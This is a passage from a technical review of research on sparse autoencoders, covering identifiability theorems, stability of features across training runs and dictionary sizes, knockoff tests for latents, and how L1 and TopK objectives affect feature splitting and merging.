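- **Overlap.** The dictionary satisfies the approximate restricted isometry property.
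- **Supports.** For every atom, two supports occur that have only that atom in common. Any two atoms also occur in supports that don't overlap.
- **Strengths.** The codes with a given support fill a region of positive volume in k dimensions, instead of lying on a thinner surface.
- **Error.** The reconstruction is within ε of x on every input, and ε is below a limit set by the other conditions.
- **Data and codes.** The inputs are bounded, and each code is the least-squares fit for its support.

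The two dictionaries and their codes then agree, apart from order and sign, to within errors proportional to ε. If the other quantities stay fixed, these errors vanish as ε approaches zero.

The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's, with near-equality in place of equality. Each support in the first SAE spans a k-dimensional space, which must lie close to a space spanned by a support in the second SAE because the reconstruction errors are small. If two supports in the first SAE share a single atom, the matching supports in the second therefore also share a single atom, and these two atoms correspond. The isometry condition keeps the spaces far enough apart to make the match unambiguous.

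When Nelson and colleagues formalised the argument in the proof checker Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original condition on strengths was too weak and replaced it. They also found that the theorem doesn't need the least-squares condition or non-overlapping supports. Lean has checked the main argument and the error bounds, but they have not formalised the step that derives one of the argument's premises from the new condition on strengths.

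The theorem's limit on the error is very strict. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, δ would be about 0.75. With that δ, k = 40 and inputs of length one, the error on every input must be at most about 0.002. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia had typical errors of about 0.4. The theorem therefore identifies what helps runs agree, but doesn't guarantee it for these SAEs.

Nelson and colleagues also state that they cannot claim that they recover a particular ground truth or that the codes will remain identifiable on other kinds of data. The first limit matters for parent and child features. If the labrador feature never occurs without the dog feature, the true dictionary fails the condition on supports, just as it fails the one in Hillar and Sommer's theorem. An absorbing dictionary can meet the condition because its labrador latent can be active without the dog latent.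 Two runs could then meet all the conditions and agree on the wrong features.

### Three changes to the SAE

Nelson and colleagues changed three parts of the TopK SAE:

1. **Signed latents.** AbsTopK keeps the k encoder outputs with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. One latent can then do the work of two with opposite atoms.
2. **Dictionary conditioning.** The loss includes a penalty on the overlap score described above.
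3. **A stronger encoder.** The encoder updates its code five times, using a learned matrix that lets latents influence one another.

The identifiable SAE (iSAE) has the first two changes, and iSAE-ME has all three. Each SAE in the table had 4,096 latents and k = 40. Dictionary agreement is the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from two runs. Support agreement is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

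| Data | SAE | Squared error | Dictionary agreement | Support agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random atoms | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia 160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
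| DINOv2 (images) | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

On synthetic data, iSAE-ME was almost perfectly stable. But the test favoured signed latents, because the 4,096 true features had both positive and negative activations. An ordinary TopK SAE would need 8,192 latents, one for each sign of each feature.

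The encoder also limited support agreement in this test. Nelson and colleagues replaced it with orthogonal matching pursuit, a version of matching pursuit that refits all the activations after selecting each feature. With the AbsTopK dictionaries, this raised support agreement from 0.487 to 0.914.

The results on real activations were mixed. On Pythia, two TopK runs shared about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token. Signed latents alone raised this to about 31. Adding the overlap penalty lowered it, but the penalty helped on DINOv2. The stronger encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error on both models, but its dictionaries and supports agreed least between runs. On Pythia, iSAE-ME's activation values differed less between runs than TopK's, but this was not the case on DINOv2.

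Orthogonal matching pursuit gave less consistent supports than the SAEs' encoders on both models, so the encoders don't seem to be the main problem there. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training runs settle on different solutions, though they note that 4,096 latents may also be too few.

### Knockoff tests for individual latents

Someone who checks thousands of latents against a label, such as whether a film review is positive, will find some that match by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method, Model-X knockoffs, to limit the expected share of these false discoveries among the latents it selects.

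1. Generate an artificial copy of each latent, called a knockoff. The copies have the same pattern of correlations as the real latents but carry no extra information about the label.
2. Train an L1-penalised classifier to predict the label from the latents and their knockoffs together.
3. Score each latent by the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff. An irrelevant latent is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one.
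4. Find the smallest threshold t at which the number of scores of −t or below, plus one, is at most 10% of the number of scores of t or above. Keep the latents that score at least t.

The large negative scores provide an estimate of how many irrelevant latents have large positive scores by chance.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in an SAE on Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method kept 129 of the 512 latents. The rule in step 4 implies that at most 11 latents had equally large negative scores.

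If the knockoffs imitate the latents correctly, on average at most 10% of the selected latents should be irrelevant to the label once the other latents are known. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the 10% limit is only approximate.

Even with perfect knockoffs, the test can only show that a latent is linked to sentiment, not that it is a true feature. A latent that mixes two features can pass if one of them is related to sentiment, and a true feature for computer code would probably fail. Two identical latents for a relevant feature would both count as irrelevant, because neither adds information about sentiment once the other is known. The method rejected 75% of latents, which Enkhbayar describes as noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't support that conclusion.

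## Do larger dictionaries keep the same features?

As the number of latents grows, the L1 loss favours finer and finer atoms, until every ray of data has its own atom. If real SAEs behave this way, the features they learn depend mainly on how many latents they have. Peng and colleagues argue nearly the opposite for SAEs with a fixed number of active latents, saying that a larger dictionary keeps the common features of a smaller one and adds rarer ones.

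### The smallest exact dictionary

They assume that x = Az, where z is non-negative and has at most K active features. The dictionary must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, meaning that there is a fixed γ > 0 such that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Finally, the data must be rich enough that, for every set of K features, the activations that occur do not all fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces.

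Suppose a rival dictionary meets the same lower bound and reproduces every input exactly, using m atoms in total and at most k per input. The theorem has three parts:

- k cannot be less than K, however many atoms the rival has.
- If k = K and m = M, the rival is the true dictionary.
- If m is less than M, k must be at least 2K.

The factor of two can't be improved in general. For example, three features could lie in a plane at (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), with only one active at a time. A dictionary without the diagonal atom can still reproduce every input, but it needs two atoms instead of one for inputs along the diagonal.

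The proof of the third part links each true atom to the rival atoms that represent it. Any K true atoms can be active together, so they link to at most k rivals in total. Any group of up to 2K true atoms is linearly independent, so it links to at least as many rivals as it has members.

1. If the rival dictionary is smaller, some group of true atoms links to fewer rivals than it has members. The smallest such group has more than 2K members.
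2. Set one member aside. By Hall's marriage theorem, each of the others can be paired with a different rival.
3. Starting from the member set aside, add the others one at a time, joining each to an earlier member that also links to its paired rival. The result is a tree in which every branch stands for a different rival.
4. Cut out a connected piece with 2K branches and colour its 2K + 1 atoms alternately black and white. One colour has at most K atoms, but every branch touches it. Those atoms therefore link to at least 2K rivals, so k is at least 2K.

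Peng and colleagues prove that, for almost every choice of atom directions, a smaller dictionary needs a much larger k, at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, removing 10% of the atoms would raise k to at least 411, however small K is.

An alternative dictionary with more than M atoms and k = K must contain every true atom, by Hillar and Sommer's intersection argument. Its extra atoms are never used. Under these assumptions, feature splitting would stop once the dictionary was large enough.

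### Dictionaries that are too small

SAEs probably have fewer latents than there are features, and their reconstructions are never exact. The recovery principle covers this case under the following conditions:

- **Dictionary.** It satisfies the same lower bound and uses at most K atoms per input. Its average squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.
- **Supports.** Exactly K features are active on every input. Whenever one feature is active, any other is absent with at least some fixed probability.
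- **Strengths.** For each support, the activations spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, without large gaps or spikes.

Let p_i be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the average number of features active on an input, excluding the m most common features. A dictionary with m atoms recovers both the direction and activity of feature i if p_i ≥ C × T(m), for a constant C that does not depend on m or M. As m grows, the most common features therefore meet this condition first and continue to meet it.

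The proof first shows that if the dictionary reconstructs the inputs sharing one true support well, some set of K learned atoms must span nearly the same space as the true atoms in that support. It then intersects such spaces to isolate single atoms. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the general versions of their theorems, and they provide proofs checked in Lean.

The guarantee is far too weak to predict what happens at the dictionary sizes used in practice. With K = 2 and γ = 0.5, the constants in the proof make C larger than 10²⁷. Even with all constants set to 1, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.6, the theorem covers only about 23 features in a dictionary of 4,096 latents and about 83 in one of 131,072.

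Simulations give much better results. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of several sizes on data with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with 8 features active on each input. They counted two latents as a match if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.8. When the feature frequencies were close to that power law and k was 8, about 95% of the latents in each SAE had a match in every larger one. Setting k far too low reduced this share sharply.

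### When a merged atom stops paying

Peng and colleagues explain the principle with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for the pair would save space in a small vocabulary but would be awkward for describing a tree alone.

For example, suppose that "tree", "sidewalk" and "bicycle" have perpendicular directions and strength 1. Every input contains a tree, a sidewalk or both, and 5% of inputs also contain a bicycle. A share s of inputs contains a tree or a sidewalk but not both, with each equally common. The dictionary has two latents, and both may be active on the same input.

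With separate atoms for tree and sidewalk, the only error comes from bicycles, and it averages 0.05. If one atom represents tree and sidewalk together, the other latent can represent bicycles. But the merged atom reconstructs a lone tree as half a tree and half a sidewalk, for an error of 0.5, so the average error is s/2, where s is the fraction of inputs on which tree and sidewalk occur apart. Merging therefore gives a lower average error only when s is less than 10%.

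With three latents and k = 3, the true dictionary has no error, so the merged atom has no advantage. But if k = 2, the true dictionary has some error whenever all three objects are present. In that case, replacing the sidewalk atom with the merged one lowers the error if s is below about 17%. Extra latents therefore remove the advantage of merging only if k is also large enough.

### Parents that disappear and return

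A parent and child violate the condition on supports, because the parent is always active when the child is. A separate theorem covers families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If a family is common enough, the dictionary has a latent that is active when the parent is and one latent for each child.

This theorem guarantees which features are active, but not their directions. If we add a multiple of the child's activation to the parent's and subtract the same multiple of the parent's direction from the child's, x stays the same. Absorption makes the opposite change, which lowers the parent's activation. The theorem rules out absorption by assuming that the child is sometimes much stronger than the parent, so the parent's activation would have to become negative. Our earlier example of dog and labrador, with fixed and equal strengths,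 would not meet this assumption.

Peng and colleagues also sketch what happens in smaller dictionaries, using the features "pet", "cat" and "dog". With one latent, the best atom mixes all three features, and the latent is active for every pet. With two latents, the atoms are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent is active for both animals. With three latents, each feature can have its own atom, so a "pet" latent can again be active for both.

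As in the dog example, if the strengths were fixed, replacing the merged atoms would bring no benefit, even with a third latent available. The parent gets its own latent again only if the ratio of parent to child strength varies and k is large enough for both to be active.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. They raised k in steps from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the two largest.

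They counted a latent as persistent if its atom had a one-to-one match in every larger SAE, with cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At 4,096 latents, about 70% were persistent. Using correlations between activations instead of cosines gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. The table includes two controls, one comparing SAEs of the same size trained from different seeds and one retraining the smaller SAE with k = 128.

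| Latents | Gemini: shared between two seeds | Gemini: persistent | Gemini: persistent, k = 128 | Nemotron: persistent | Nemotron: persistent, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

At 32,768 latents, fewer than half of the Gemini latents persist when the dictionary size changes, but only 54.5% reappear in an SAE of the same size trained with a different seed. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from differences between runs rather than the change in size. Size matters more at 512 latents, where runs agree closely.

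As predicted, common latents were more likely to persist. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different data will share the features that are common in both datasets. Across five training mixtures, pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents shared 26–59% of their atoms. Principal components shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%, but they are an easy baseline to beat because small changes in the data can rotate components with similar variances. Eight of the ten pairs of mixtures also had some data in common.

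To test hierarchies, Peng and colleagues looked for single latents that matched known labels: the first one or two letters of a word, the country and continent of a city, and the ranks of biological classification. Average F1 for every level was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For continents, they had to embed the question "what continent is [city] in", because they couldn't reliably detect continents with any SAE from the city names alone.

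The Gemini latent for words starting with "a" is an example of a parent that disappears and returns. For each prefix, the table gives the share of words that activated the latent.

| Latents | k | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs also had k = 128. So the larger k, rather than the extra latents, seems to have restored the parent. Peng and colleagues also suggest that splitting may come mainly from setting k too low.

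### What else could produce these results

A cosine threshold of 0.7 is too loose to separate true features from mixtures. The merged tree-and-sidewalk atom has a cosine of 0.71 with "tree", so it could count as persistent if a larger SAE had only the separate atoms. A related problem is that the "a" latent in the SAE with 2,048 latents missed most words starting with "ab", even though its atom was already close to the one in the largest SAE. The one-to-one matching and the activation test make such cases less likely to count as persistent, but neither rules them out.

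Agreement can be high even with a stricter threshold. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports that in the early layers of a model trained on molecules, over 80% of a smaller SAE's features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a feature in a larger one. Agreement varied with depth.

Atoms that cover a curved feature could pass even that threshold. If a small SAE covers a circle with four evenly spaced atoms and a larger one uses 24, each of the four is within 7.5 degrees of an atom in the larger SAE, which gives a cosine above 0.99. All four would count as persistent, although neither set of atoms is the correct one.

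Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model how an SAE divides its latents among such features. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, the best SAE gives one latent to each of the most common features. The recovery principle predicts the same order, but they assume that latents match features rather than proving it.

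If a common feature is curved, an SAE may lower its loss more by adding latents to that feature than by using them for a rare one. In one simulation with a single common curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. But toy SAEs soon stopped adding latents to a curved feature when the points on its curve also varied in strength. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case describes real models.

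Repetitive data could also make latents stable across dictionary sizes. The hierarchy that Peng and colleagues extracted from their largest Gemini SAE includes a latent for a stock sentence about calories and another for the standard note on "percent daily values". SAEs of any size would probably learn a latent for text repeated this often, whether or not it is a basic feature of the model. Latents shared by SAEs trained on different datasets are better evidence against this explanation than latents that persist across sizes.

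### Why L1 dictionaries keep splitting

The best evidence against a stable set of features comes from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained L1 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest SAE at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so it had missed some information altogether, which agrees with the recovery principle.

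Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the atoms of an SAE with 49,152 latents, to see whether those atoms were themselves sparse sums. The second SAE explained 55% of the atoms' variance, using about four of its 2,304 directions for each atom. The atom for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for science, famous people and Germany, among others. The researchers conclude that larger SAEs learn combinations of features. Overlap between directions doesn't prove this by itself, since a true "Einstein" feature could have a direction similar to that of "scientist".

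In these SAEs, the L1 penalty stayed the same while the dictionary grew 128-fold, and L0 rose only from 35 to 44. The combinations would be due to too few active latents under Peng and colleagues' theory, and to the L1 penalty itself under Dorrell's. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the two theories don't contradict each other, because they describe different problems.

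| | Peng and colleagues | Dorrell, wide limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of activity | None for up to K active latents; more are not allowed | λ per unit of activation |
| Dictionary | Small groups of atoms must not nearly cancel | Any atoms of length one |
| Data | Strengths vary continuously | A finite set of inputs |
| Size | Fewer latents than features | Enough latents for every ray |
| Solution | Error within a constant factor of the best | Exact optimum |
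| Closest SAE | TopK with a suitable k | ReLU with an L1 penalty |

**Objective.** An L1 dictionary with unlimited latents can contain atoms for "tree", "sidewalk" and the merged pair. As in the labrador example, the merged atom then lowers the L1 penalty no matter how often the two features occur apart. With TopK, if k is fixed and large enough, adding the merged atom doesn't reduce the loss. The lower bound also rules out having all three atoms, because they are linearly dependent. TopK training doesn't enforce that bound, so a real TopK SAE could still use spare latents to learn merged atoms.

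JumpReLU SAEs are closer to the L1 case, since each active latent adds a penalty to the training loss. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports results that fit this account. It measures how reliably latents respond to texts similar to those that activate them. In JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at 1 million. At a given dictionary size, sensitivity was higher when more latents were active.

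**Size relative to the data.** A finite dataset cannot meet the richness condition when K is 2 or more, because finitely many points lie on finitely many lines. A dictionary with one atom per input can therefore reproduce any finite dataset using a single active latent for each input, without contradicting the uniqueness theorem. The experiments were far from that extreme. The largest SAEs on the embedding models had nearly 700 texts per latent, and Leask and colleagues' largest had about 3,000 tokens per latent. The combinations found in these experiments must come from the pressure to merge features at ordinary dictionary sizes, not from having one latent per input.

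For k perpendicular features of equal strength, the true code has an L1 norm √k times that of a single merged atom. With two active features, the true dictionary is within a factor of about 1.4 of the L1 optimum when λ is small, so training that only gets within that factor could return either the true dictionary or the merged one. With 64 active features, the factor is 8, and the L1 penalty favors merging much more strongly.

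A fixed k has its own weakness in language models. Peng and colleagues tested only text embeddings and suggest the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and updates, as a natural next step. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the residual streams they studied. TopK doesn't penalise activation strength, so it doesn't favour one atom along this direction over several tilted atoms whose components in other directions cancel, and different training runs produced different sets of atoms.

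Adding an L1 penalty to TopK favours the single atom, because tilted atoms need larger activations. On GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another run from 6% to 95%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. A small L1 penalty can therefore make features more stable, even though it favours merged atoms in very large dictionaries. Removing the dominant direction before training also stabilised the most important latents. But across the whole dictionary, only 44–68% of latents reappeared in another run, which would limit how much persistence a test across dictionary sizes could find.
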